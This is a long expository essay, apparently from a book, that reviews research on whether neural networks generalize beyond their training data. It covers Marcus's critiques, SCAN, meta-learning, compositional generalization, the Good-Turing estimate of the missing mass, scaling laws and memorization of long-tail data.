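In his 1998 paper *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, Jeff Elman objected to the phrase "outside the training space". He had designed one of the networks that Marcus criticized, which read sentences word by word and predicted the next word. Most people would take the phrase to mean any input not in the training set, and networks handle those all the time. Marcus meant an input with a feature that the network had never experienced. Elman thought failure was entirely appropriate in that case, because animals fail too. Cats that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes don't develop the brain cells that respond to them, and people can't see infrared light, although pit vipers can sense it. He added that an infant comes to the laboratory after months of listening, while the network has experienced only the experiment.

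The comparison with cats applies to an input unit that has never been on, but not to a follow-up that Marcus had already run. He first trained the ten-digit network to copy all numbers, both odd and even, so that the last digit was familiar. He then trained it to reverse strings using only even numbers, and it failed to reverse odd ones. People who see that W X H becomes H X W and that H K X becomes X K H can turn S O C into C O S, even though S, O and C did not appear in the examples. These networks, by contrast, need experience of a feature in the particular task, even if they have already been trained on it in another.

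Elman also showed that his network could learn to expect "boy" as the object of a verb after seeing it only as a subject, because "boy" otherwise turned up in the same places as "girl" and other words for people. Marcus replied that this was generalization within the training space, where the network only has to work out which known category a word belongs to. Completing "a blicket is a ..." requires repeating the new word, and the network could not do this after training on "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip".

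Hadley (2001), in *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns*, pointed out a weakness in that example. Marcus gave each word its own unit, so "blicket" was completely new to the network, but to an English speaker it is a new arrangement of familiar letters and sounds. Unless Marcus could show that people also store each word as an indivisible unit, there was no reason to think that people were leaving their training space. Marcus did object to building words out of shared features. Elman's network had to signal several possible next words at once, and if those words share features, the signals mix and nobody can tell which words the network is predicting.

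Hadley also noticed that people can pick up a new pattern within seconds. After two examples, "Rose biffle biffle zarple zarple rose" and "Frog biffle biffle zarple zarple frog", they can continue "Blicket biffle biffle ...". Connections between brain cells don't change usefully that quickly, so people must be applying skills they acquired earlier. A network that starts from random weights is therefore a poor match for a person. Hadley still thought Marcus had identified a real difficulty, but he restated it as whether a single network can, as a side effect of its earlier training, pick up a new pattern almost at once. That was hard to do in 2001. A language model that continues a pattern from its prompt, with no change to its weights, is at least the right kind of system to do it.

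### Sharing weights between digits

Mitchell and Bowers returned to the original tasks and changed the network's design but not the data. They used convolution, a standard part of image classifiers, in which the network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. An image classifier needs this because it should classify a dog the same way wherever the dog appears in the image.

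In the four-digit example, weight sharing means using the same number for the weight from each digit to its matching output. Whenever a training example has a 1 in any place, the update changes that number. The last position contributes nothing to the update, as Marcus's equation requires, but the other positions do. When a 1 first appears in the last place, training has therefore already set the weight that will copy it.

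Mitchell and Bowers trained both designs on the sixteen even numbers with five binary digits and tested them on the sixteen odd ones. Over 100 runs, the ordinary network copied 12 per cent of the odd numbers correctly and the convolutional network copied all of them. The ordinary network presumably succeeded by luck, in runs where the weights that training left unchanged happened to start at helpful values.

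For the infants' task, Mitchell and Bowers shared weights between words instead of positions. Each word in the vocabulary had three inputs, which showed whether it occurred first, second or third in the sentence. The pattern "on, off, on" signals ABA for any word. After training on 32 sentences, the network classified all four test sentences correctly, although every word in them was new. The same network without weight sharing scored 45 per cent, about chance. Four test sentences are very few, but more would hardly change the result because the design treats all words identically.

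These experiments refute the general claim that neural networks can't generalize outside the training space. Marcus made a narrower claim in 1998, limiting his proof to networks that train each connection independently and mentioning other networks that could do the task. He had also answered a similar proposal from a critic, for a device that moves along the string and passes one digit at a time to a tiny network with a weight of 1. Marcus agreed that the device would copy anything, but said it was no alternative to symbols because it carried out a symbolic program (for each digit, copy the digit).

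In 2020 Marcus wrote that "any number of solutions can be hacked together" for this one problem, but that the wider difficulty of generalizing beyond the training distribution remained. By this reasoning, convolution solves one class of cases, in which a familiar item appears in a new position. Mitchell and Bowers's work partly supports this, because the design that copied odd numbers did not work on the infants' task, and they had to devise a different kind of sharing for it. They see weight sharing and algebraic rules as two ways to meet the same requirement, that the answer shouldn't depend on which item fills a slot.

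Whether to call the convolutional network symbolic matters more to psychologists than to the argument about data. Sixteen examples were enough once the designers had built in the right assumption, and without it no quantity of even numbers would have been enough. But the designers had to know which assumption to build in, and nobody has a complete list of the assumptions a system will need for an open-ended task.

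### Transformers beyond the trained length

Current language models use the transformer design, which applies the same weights at every position in a text. The 1998 proof therefore doesn't apply to a familiar symbol in a new place, because the weights that handle it there were already trained at other positions. The proof would still apply to a symbol that never occurred in training, since nothing would have adjusted the input weights for that symbol. But language models break text into short pieces, and almost any new word, including "blicket", consists of pieces that occurred in the training text. If those pieces count as the features, "blicket" is inside a language model's training space, much as Hadley said it was inside a person's.

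A transformer can still fail on strings longer than those it was trained on. It needs a position encoding, a signal that marks where each symbol stands. If a designer gives every position its own learned weights and trains on strings of up to 100 symbols, the weights for position 101 stay at their random values, like those for the last binary digit. Many current models calculate the encoding from a formula instead, so they have no untrained weights of this kind, but longer strings still produce signals that the rest of the network was not trained on. Marcus gave an early example of failure with length in 2020. A system that had learned arithmetic from examples could add up to six 1s but failed with seven or more.

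*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) repeats the identity experiment with transformers trained from scratch to copy binary strings of up to 100 digits and then tested on longer strings. The models did not copy reliably beyond the trained length with standard position encodings, but they did much better with encodings that treat text as two-dimensional. As with convolution, a change in design extended the range. Results also varied noticeably between training runs, especially near the edge of the trained range, so a single trained model would be weak evidence either way.

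In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026), researchers trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 symbols. Accuracy stayed near 100 per cent on short strings but fell abruptly beyond a length that differed from model to model. The researchers explain the drop with a theorem that every transformer has a length beyond which it cannot produce most strings, whatever the prompt. The theorem concerns what a network can represent, whereas Marcus's proof concerned what it can learn. He had written in 1998 that every finite machine, and every person, runs out of capacity somewhere, so such limits can't decide between theories. The copying test alone doesn't show which kind of limit the models hit.

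A model can also extend its own range. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, a 2025 paper, describes a transformer first trained on two million strings of one to ten digits. In each round, the model copied 50,000 strings one digit longer than before, and the researchers trained it on its own answers. After about 100 rounds, it copied strings of more than 120 digits perfectly. The method works because the model is usually right just beyond its training range, and the researchers found that filtering out bad answers was crucial to sustaining the process. The method would have failed with the 1998 network because its answers for odd numbers were wrong from the beginning, and training on them would have reinforced the mistake.

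How far a transformer can generalize past its trained length also depends on the task. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) studied models that write out intermediate steps while tracking how a series of actions changes something. In one group of tasks, exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, as with turning a dial. Models trained on short series of these actions were nearly perfect on much longer ones. In another group, the actions were like shuffles, where many different actions can move an item to the same place. Here the models could handle series longer only by a constant factor, until the researchers repeatedly doubled the length and had the model label its own new examples. Distance from the training examples therefore isn't enough to predict whether a model will fail outside its trained range.

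Theorists have since looked for conditions that guarantee a network will generalize, rather than one that guarantees failure, as Marcus did. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) builds on a 2025 proof about C-RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers compute. The proof shows that, under an idealized learning procedure, transformers are certain to generalize to longer inputs on exactly the problems that C-RASP can express. The 2026 paper examines how long the training strings must be before a learner can be sure of all longer ones. To make the question manageable, it leaves out the step-by-step weight changes of gradient-based training, on which the 1998 proof depended. Such a guarantee shows that a suitable learner would find the right rule, but not whether a network trained in the usual way will.

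## New combinations of familiar things

The 1998 network failed on odd numbers because one part of the input, a 1 in the last place, was new to it. In most unusual situations, only the combination of parts is new. For example, the recordings already contain each part of the scene in which the police horse crosses against the light on a snowy night.

Combinations are the most common source of novelty because their number multiplies with each added feature. Suppose a street scene has ten features, such as the weather, the light and the kind of road user, and each feature has ten possible values. That makes 10 billion possible scenes. A car that recorded a different one every second would need about 317 years to record them all. A training set of a million different scenes would contain one in 10,000 of them, so if all scenes were equally likely, 99.99 per cent of later scenes would be new even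 though every part of them was familiar.

But those 10 billion scenes contain only 100 values, ten for each feature. A system that recognizes each value separately and has learned how values combine could handle all the scenes after seeing examples of the 100 values. Researchers call this ability compositional generalization.

Both numbers are too extreme for real scenes. Some combinations are far more likely than others, so a million recordings cover much more than a ten-thousandth of what happens. Features also affect one another. For example, a horse looks different in the dark, and a car needs longer to stop on a wet road. If features interact only in pairs, the system has to learn about 4,500 pairs of values (45 pairs of features, with 100 combinations each), which is still manageable. If all ten features interact in an arbitrary way, there is no rule to learn, and the system would have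 to memorize every scene.

Marcus's best reason for thinking that more data never covers the world was that possible situations multiply. How much this matters depends on whether networks generalize compositionally. If they do, most of the 10 billion scenes stop being a problem, but otherwise the gaps in the data remain a problem, because even huge collections leave most combinations out. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) counted pairs of nouns and adjectives in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, and found that most pairs never occurred. Some of the missing or very rare pairs were plausible, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple".

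### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Marcus's example of a tipped-over school bus comes from *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used detailed 3D models of 30 objects a driver might see, including a school bus and a fire truck, to make pictures for Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google. When the objects were upright and at an ordinary distance, the classifier got 83 per cent of the pictures right, slightly better than its score on real ImageNet photographs. When the researchers placed and rotated the objects at random, the classifier got only about 3 per cent right for the median object.

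That figure doesn't estimate how often a car would make a mistake, because buses are rarely upside down and many of the random positions were far from the camera, which made the object small. In a second, more informative test, the researchers started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one thing at a time. They could typically find a rotation of only 8 to 10 degrees that caused a mistake. The classifier also got some real photographs of objects in odd poses wrong, including one of an overturned school bus.

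Alcorn and colleagues then tried to fix this by adding pictures of the 30 objects in random poses to the training data of AlexNet, an older classifier. Its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.7 to 6.7 per cent, but on seven other objects from the same categories it fell only from 99.8 to 89.2 per cent. So the network had mostly learned what these particular objects look like from many angles, and little about how rotation changes the appearance of objects in general. Thirty objects may be too few to learn that from. Alcorn and colleagues thought many more might help, but they expected better results from networks that represent objects in three dimensions.

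In 2017, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, and two colleagues described the same difficulty in a passage that Marcus quoted. Convolution handles changes in an object's position, but not other changes of viewpoint. For those, designers must add either feature detectors or labelled examples, and the number they need grows exponentially.

### Learning to "jump twice"

With photographs, a network has to identify the parts before it can combine them. An experiment with written commands removes most of the difficulty of identifying the parts.

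In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic. For example, someone who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" also understands "jump twice". They argued that neural networks lack this property. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the claim on more recent networks with a small artificial language called SCAN. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, each of which corresponds to exactly one sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turn left, then jump. "Jump around right" means turn right and jump, four times over. The networks were recurrent, meaning they read the command one word at a time and then produced the actions one at a time. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions and trained each one five times on every test.

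They divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways:

| Test commands | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

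The result on the random split shows that networks can do well with little training data. One network scored about 93 per cent after training on only 4 per cent of the commands, or roughly 840. However, the test commands were not very new, because most of them joined two phrases with "and" or "after", and both phrases had usually appeared in the training data.

Both low scores came from combinations that a simple rule would cover. On the length split, the best network often stopped too early, but it reached only 60.2 per cent even when the researchers told it how many actions to produce. "Turn left" was easier than "jump" because the network had seen the action for "turn left" in many commands, such as "walk left", but had seen the action for "jump" only with the single-word command. The network's internal representation of "jump" had almost nothing in common with those of "run" and "walk",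 so what it had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump".

Lake and Baroni admitted that the "jump" test may be unfair, since nothing in the training data showed that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. So they added a few combined "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 added, the best network got 38.3 per cent of the remaining ones right, with 16 it got 77.8 per cent, and with 32 it got 88.4 per cent. The network learned to combine "jump" with other words gradually, whereas a system with a rule would have needed one or two examples. This is probably part of why neural networks need so much training data.

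In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues found that SCAN doesn't always measure the kind of generalization its designers intended. They made a reversed version, in which networks turn actions back into commands, and networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on it. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Baroni and others replaced the isolated "jump" with new arrangements of words that the network had already seen in combinations, such as "jump around right". This answered the complaint that the network had no evidence about how to use "jump", but the networks still did not learn the rules. Convolutional networks did better on SCAN, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) their mistakes were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules either.

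Marcus cited Lake and Baroni's result as confirmation of what he and Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted. The review *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) also concluded that recurrent networks generalize by a fuzzy kind of similarity, as Marcus and Fodor had conjectured. That is good evidence for the first step of Marcus's argument for the networks of that time.

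### Training a network to combine

Six years later the same two researchers reported a way to pass the "jump" test. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network on a long series of small learning problems so that it would get better at learning new ones, a method called meta-learning. The network was a small standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights and no built-in symbols or rules.

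In each small problem, or episode, a program makes up a random set of rules that turn invented words into rows of coloured circles. In one set, "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue one, and "fep" means that the circle before it appears three times, so "dax fep" gives three red circles. The network receives a handful of examples and a new instruction, such as "lug fep", and has to produce the right circles. The training program then adjusts the weights and moves on to another episode, in which the words mean something else. Memorizing the meanings is therefore useless, and the network can succeed only by working them out from the examples and combining them. After 100,000 different episodes, the researchers fixed the weights and tested the network on rules it had not seen.

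The researchers gave the same test to 25 people, who studied 14 examples and then answered 10 new instructions. People gave the answer that follows from the rules 80.7 per cent of the time, and the network 82.4 per cent. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5 per cent and the network 77.8 per cent. The researchers had deliberately included human-like mistakes in the training answers, about as often as people make them, so it is less impressive that the network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as giving one circle for every word. When the most systematic version of the network gave only its most probable answers, it made no mistakes.

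For SCAN, Lake and Baroni created episodes by swapping the meanings of the words. An ordinary transformer got 99.27 per cent of the "jump" combinations wrong, while one trained with meta-learning got 0.22 per cent wrong. But the transformer trained with meta-learning got every command wrong on the length split. It also failed completely on three kinds of new and more complex sentence structure in COGS, which tests whether a network can translate English sentences into logical formulas.

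Lake and Baroni said they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Their result also looks like an answer to Marcus, because a standard network without symbols passed a test he had used as evidence, and only its training had changed. The network also picked up a new pattern almost at once because of earlier practice, as Hadley had asked for in 2001.

Other researchers think that the challenge has not been met. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that such systems can do these tasks, if at all, only within a very narrow form of meta-learning. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) concludes that networks with a general-purpose design still don't behave systematically. It also objects that these networks don't explain why systematicity is a basic property of minds. Engineers building a driverless car can ignore that second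 objection, because they don't need to explain human thought.

The best evidence for Marcus's side comes from Lake and Baroni themselves. They concluded that the method works when a new episode comes from the same distribution as the training episodes, but that meta-learning alone won't let a standard network handle episodes from outside it. So the first step of Marcus's argument still holds if "training examples" is replaced with "training episodes". This is still a large improvement, because each kind of episode covers a huge number of individual cases. But the researchers wrote the program that generated the episodes and knew what sort of rules the test would use. They could do this because the domain was closed, and it isn't possible in an open-ended setting such as a street.

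### Whether scale is enough

If special training can produce compositional generalization, perhaps enough ordinary training can too. Early evidence was discouraging. *-CFQ* (2020), a study of networks that translate questions into database queries, found that extra data kept helping but new combinations remained difficult at every training size. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment on a similar task, in which larger language models given extra training on the task generally did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. Models that only received examples in their prompts improved with size, but smaller models with extra training still beat them.

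Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) got a more positive result with artificial data in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. Each task was a small mathematical function, which they built by adding together a few blocks of numbers from a fixed collection. Choosing 3 blocks out of 16 already allows 560 selections, and each block could also vary in strength. An ordinary network received an input and a description of the task, and had to calculate the function's output. The researchers then tested it on selections they had kept out of training.

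The network got better at new selections as the number of training tasks and the size of the network increased. The improvement with size was not guaranteed, because a larger network also has more room to memorize. When tasks used up to 3 of 16 blocks, a large enough network accounted for at least 95 per cent of the variation in the correct outputs with each of the six ways the researchers described the task. The number of training tasks it needed also grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, as expected from the counting argument.

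Redhardt and colleagues offer an explanation. The number of units needed to memorize every task grows exponentially with the number of blocks, but they proved that a network can approximate all the tasks with a number of units that grows only linearly. As the collection gets larger, the general solution becomes much simpler than memorization, and training often seems to favour simple solutions. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*. They were right to add "can", because they did not prove that training always finds the general solution.

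Uselis and colleagues trained image classifiers to name two features of a picture, such as a digit and its colour, and kept some combinations out of training. With three digits, three colours and six of the nine combinations in training, the networks were almost perfect on those six, but accuracy on the digits fell by around 78 per cent on the other three. In another test, each value appeared in only one combination in training. Using four times as many pictures of the same combinations made little difference, and accuracy on new combinations stayed 60 to 80 per cent lower.

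The second test was impossible in one respect, because the training data could not show the network that colour was irrelevant. If every 3 in the training data is red and every red digit is a 3, the network can recognize a 3 by its colour, and more data from the same source will not reveal the mistake. Adding one green 3 would do more to correct it than adding a million red ones.

More variety in the training data did improve accuracy. Networks trained on 25 to 75 per cent of the possible combinations were about 60 to 80 per cent accurate on the rest, and those trained on more than 75 per cent exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on most of the picture collections. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers deliberately picked the version of each network that did best on the test.

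The networks that generalized well had a simple internal structure. The list of numbers that represented a red 3 was close to the list for "red" plus the list for "3". If this held exactly, a system could work out a green 4 that it had never seen:

green 4 = green 3 + red 4 − red 3

Uselis and colleagues proved that, under some further conditions, two combinations for each value are then enough to get all the others right. For ten digits and ten colours, that means 20 combinations out of 100. But their networks developed the structure fully only after training on more than 75 per cent of the combinations, which left less than a quarter to generalize to. If real street scenes required a similar share, compositional generalization would do little to reduce the amount of training data needed.

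It's not clear that they would, because the two studies differ. Redhardt and colleagues gave their network a description that specified the parts of each task, while the image classifiers had to find the parts in the pixels, where one feature can serve as a proxy for another. Redhardt and colleagues also combined more parts at once, and generalization improved as the number of possible tasks grew.

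An experiment with robots supports the same conclusion. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned to carry out commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. They practised a third of the possible commands, and the researchers tested them on the rest. With 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, success on new commands reached 85.1 per cent. With 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns, it was 29 per cent. Robots with the larger vocabulary also practised more commands, 60 instead of 16, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

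### Large models on odd combinations

Uselis and colleagues examined several large models, whose much more varied training might already have given them the useful structure. These included CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. The researchers estimated the list of numbers for each value from only two combinations and used it to classify new ones. In every picture collection, the best model exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on some feature, but no model did so on everything. CLIP was better with colour and DINOv2 with shape. The models therefore had part of the structure, and how much they had depended on the feature.

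Redhardt and colleagues tested four image generators (FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion) on more than two dozen kinds of strange request, such as a panda in a Hawaiian shirt with melons for eyes, or an object inside a container inside another container. A separate AI model judged whether each picture was right. Success varied widely between kinds of request, and the same kinds tended to be difficult for all four generators. The researchers also tried to read the requested parts from each generator's internal activity with a simple linear formula. Pictures were more often right where this worked better, and the relationship accounted for 49 to 76 per cent of the variation in success.

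This fits the results from the artificial tasks, where networks that generalized also kept the parts separately readable. It doesn't show that readable parts cause success, since an easy request could produce both. The generators date from 2023 and 2024, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well the best current ones perform.

### What the training data must contain

Redhardt and colleagues also varied which combinations the network saw, and identified three conditions. One is that every part has to appear somewhere in training. A delivery robot that went on sale after the last recording fails this condition. Another is that the parts have to be connected, meaning that every group of parts must sometimes appear with parts outside the group. If horses appeared only in daytime recordings and trams only at night, the data might not be enough to determine how a horse looks at night.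 For their artificial tasks, the researchers proved that without this connection several rules fit the training data equally well, so no learner can be sure of finding the right one.

The original "jump" test did not meet this condition, because "jump" never appeared with any other word in training. Meeting the condition wasn't enough either. When training included eight commands that combined "jump" with other words, the original network still got most of the other combinations wrong. People pass such tests because they assume that a new verb works like other verbs, and meta-learning led the 2023 network to treat new verbs the same way.

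The remaining condition helps explain this. Accuracy did not suffer when a few parts were much more common than the rest, but it dropped noticeably when a few parts were rare. A network that sees a part in only a few combinations can memorize those combinations. Snow and darkness, which occur with almost everything, are therefore easier to combine than a police horse that appears in four clips, even though all three are in the training data.

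In an artificial task, the researcher knows every part and can make sure that each one appears often enough and in combination with enough other parts. For real data, as Redhardt and colleagues point out, the process that generates the combinations is mostly unknown, and it is still an open question how to choose training data that meets these conditions.

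## The long tail: how much stays unseen as data grows

A company that records city streets for two years may have only four clips of a police horse. According to steps 2 and 3 of the argument, gaps like this never close completely. How much this matters depends on what share of events falls into the gaps and how fast that share shrinks as the data grow. Statisticians can calculate both under certain assumptions.

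### An average that keeps rising

The computer scientist Hector Levesque warns about rare events in *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*, excerpted in the magazine Nautilus. He imagines estimating the average of a trillion numbers from a random sample. The first five numbers are 2, 1, 1, 54 and 2, which average 12. The next five include a 934, which raises the average to 100. By the thousandth number, a value of 1 million has raised it to roughly 1,000. After a million numbers, a value of 10 billion has raised it to roughly 10,000, where it stays until the sample reaches a billion numbers.

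By then the sample average looks settled, but the true average is 100,000. The collection contains 1,000 numbers of about 100 trillion each, which make up most of the total. Each draw has a one-in-a-billion chance of picking one of them, so a sample of a billion numbers misses them all about 37 per cent of the time.

Levesque then treats each number as the deaths a new technology would cause in one simulated year, and compares these totals with the roughly 36,000 people who died on American roads in 2012. The technology causes fewer than 10,000 deaths in 99.9 per cent of the simulations, but it causes a million deaths in one in a thousand and wipes out humanity in one in a million.

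Rare events can matter because there are so many kinds of them that one or another happens often, or because a single one has severe consequences. Levesque's example is about consequences, since a system that failed only on the huge numbers would still be right 99.9999999 per cent of the time. When Marcus says that there is always something new, he mostly means that rare events of one kind or another happen often.

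Both matter in driving. But the cost of one crash has a ceiling, so the average cost eventually settles (unless a fault affects a whole fleet at once), even if proving that a car is very safe takes an enormous number of miles. The calculations below cover only frequency. To measure risk, a company would also have to work out what each kind of failure costs.

### Counting what appears only once

The missing mass is the probability that the next case is of a kind not yet seen. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), the problem of estimating it goes back to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Biologists now use such estimates to decide how many more genomes to sequence. The usual method, the Good-Turing estimate, needs only one division:

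missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of examples

Suppose a company sorts 10,000 clips into kinds of scene and finds 180 kinds, 90 of which appear in only one clip. It can then estimate that about 0.9 per cent (90/10,000) of new clips will show a new kind of scene. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, mention a way to see why this works. If we take one clip out of the collection and pretend that it has just arrived, its kind of scene is new only if no other clip shows it. If we do this with every clip in turn, 90 of the 10,000 will show a new kind.

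Mossel and Ohannessian also proved that no method can estimate the missing mass accurately for every possible distribution. They constructed pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples even though the missing mass is 1.4 times as large in one as in the other. The difficulty arises when probabilities fall very quickly from one kind to the next. If they fall slowly, as in a long tail, more stays unseen, but the Good-Turing estimate of how much becomes reliable as the sample grows.

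### How fast the unseen share shrinks

Rank the kinds from the most common to the rarest, and suppose that the probability of the kind at rank k is proportional to k^(−a), where a is greater than 1. The closer a is to 1, the longer the tail. After n examples, the kinds that have probably appeared are those with a probability above about 1/n, which are roughly the n^(1/a) most common ones. The missing mass is the total probability of all the later ranks. Adding up k^(−a) beyond some rank K gives something proportional to K^(1−a), and putting in K = n^(1/a) gives:

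missing mass ∝ n^(−(1 − 1/a))

At a = 2 the exponent is 1/2, so halving the missing mass takes 4 times as much data. At a = 1.1 it is 1/11, so halving takes 2^11, or about 2,000, times as much. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived the same rate, along with the constants for these two cases (0.886 and 1.177). They give the following chances that the next case is of a new kind:

| Number of examples | a = 2 | a = 1.1 |
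|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 51% |
| 1 million | 0.09% | 34% |
| 1 billion | 0.003% | 18% |
| 1 trillion | 0.00009% | 10% |

A company can estimate a from its own data. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) shows that with a long tail, the fraction of observed kinds that appear exactly once approaches 1/a. That fraction is half when a = 2 and 91 per cent when a = 1.1. In the example with 180 kinds, 90 appeared once, so a is about 2. By the paper's formula, doubling the recordings would reveal about 75 more kinds. For words, a is close to 1, because a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank (Zipf's law).

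Both sides can use these results. Advocates of scale can point out that ten times as much data always cuts the missing mass by the same proportion (68 per cent at a = 2 and 19 per cent at a = 1.1), so progress never stops. Although Step 3 is correct that finite data never cover an endless list of kinds, more data can make the uncovered share as small as anyone likes.

Marcus can answer that a steady return may be far too slow for tasks that need high reliability. Reducing the missing mass to one in a million takes about 800 billion examples at a = 2, and a 67-digit number of examples at a = 1.1. Both figures assume that the company takes cases as they come. Deliberately collecting rare cases can be faster, but may still be too slow.

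### Does the tail explain scaling laws?

Developers of language models measure loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the actual next word. Loss on new text falls as a power of the amount of training data, a pattern called a scaling law. The missing mass also falls as a power of the amount of data, and according to several theories, this similarity is not a coincidence.

Hutter analysed the simplest possible learner, which stores every example in a table and looks up each new case. It makes a mistake only when the new case is of a kind not in the table, so its error rate is the missing mass. Hutter also noted that the error of models with a fixed, finite number of parameters should fall as n^(−1/2) or faster, but that real networks improved more slowly. He conjectured that real data have unbounded complexity, which is close to step 2 of Marcus's argument. He called his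 learner "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, but thought it captured a true reason for the scaling laws.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced kinds of cases with skills and pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta. A network learns a quantum once the training data include enough examples that use it. If the usefulness of quanta has a long tail, loss falls at the same rate as the missing mass. They tested this on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions was odd. Networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, in rough order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly along the predicted curve.

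Language models fit the theory less well. In the Pythia models, predictions of most words improved at several model sizes, which suggests that a typical word depends on many quanta. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

The predicted and measured exponents don't match well either. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, proved that a scaling law follows from Zipf's law under broad assumptions. Using published estimates for real text, he calculated that such formulas predict an exponent of 0.2, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had measured about 0.095. Halving the loss takes 32 times as much data at 0.2 and about 1,500 times as much at 0.095.

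The measurements may be partly to blame. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict every next word. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving this unavoidable loss out of the calculation can make an exponent look less than half its true size. They also found a scaling law in data with no long tail. They trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by random links, and loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75.

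Another explanation doesn't depend on rare kinds. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues propose that with more data, a model can use words further back in the text. They measured how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance, and how much each extra word of context reduces uncertainty about the next word. They used these measurements to predict the exponent without fitting anything to the loss curves, and the prediction closely matched the results of models they trained on short stories and on Wikipedia articles.

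Neither side can use the smooth scaling curves of language models to work out how long the tail of the data is or what share of situations remains unseen.

### Why memorizing rare examples helps

Neural networks often fit almost all their training labels, including outliers and mistakes, which classical theory treats as a fault. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that a long tail makes such close fitting necessary. He counts a label as memorized if the network gets the example right after training on it but probably would not if trained only on the other examples.

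Suppose a collection of n bird pictures contains just one picture of a certain species seen from below. Such pictures may be so rare that another will never turn up, or they may make up about 1/n of all pictures, in which case memorizing this one will probably help later. A learner can't tell which is true from a single example, so it has to memorize the picture in either case to achieve the lowest possible error.

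Feldman considered a case with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, each with a frequency proportional to 1 divided by its rank. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones of their kind. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 17 per cent of new cases will therefore be of an unseen kind. If there are ten equally common labels and the learner has to guess the label of each unseen kind, it will be wrong nine times in ten, so even the best learner has an error rate of about 15 per cent. A learner that does not fit the single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

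Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on real networks in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They found that networks memorize some training examples that significantly improve accuracy on similar-looking test pictures. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it's unclear how far the proofs that memorization is necessary apply to more typical datasets.

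This work partly supports Marcus, because it treats some kinds of case as unpredictable until the learner has seen an example. But one example can be enough to improve accuracy on that kind as a whole, whereas Koopman, whom Marcus quoted on the overturned trailer, thought a system might need "a bunch of examples". *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized examples may also help with new combinations, so a network that has memorized one rare feature might recognize it alongside another.

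### When the world changes

All these rates assume that past and future cases come from the same distribution, which Ben-Hamou and colleagues describe as "fixed but unknown". Dębowski illustrates his proof with an imaginary text that describes an endless list of unchanging facts. But a real street can change after the last training data is recorded, for example when a new delivery robot goes on sale.

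Suppose that 0.1 per cent of next year's scenes will involve things that don't exist yet. No number of recordings from this year can reduce that share. At a = 2, a million examples bring the missing mass from existing kinds down to 0.09 per cent, so beyond that point new things account for more of what is unseen. The Good-Turing estimate leaves out these new things because it uses only past data.

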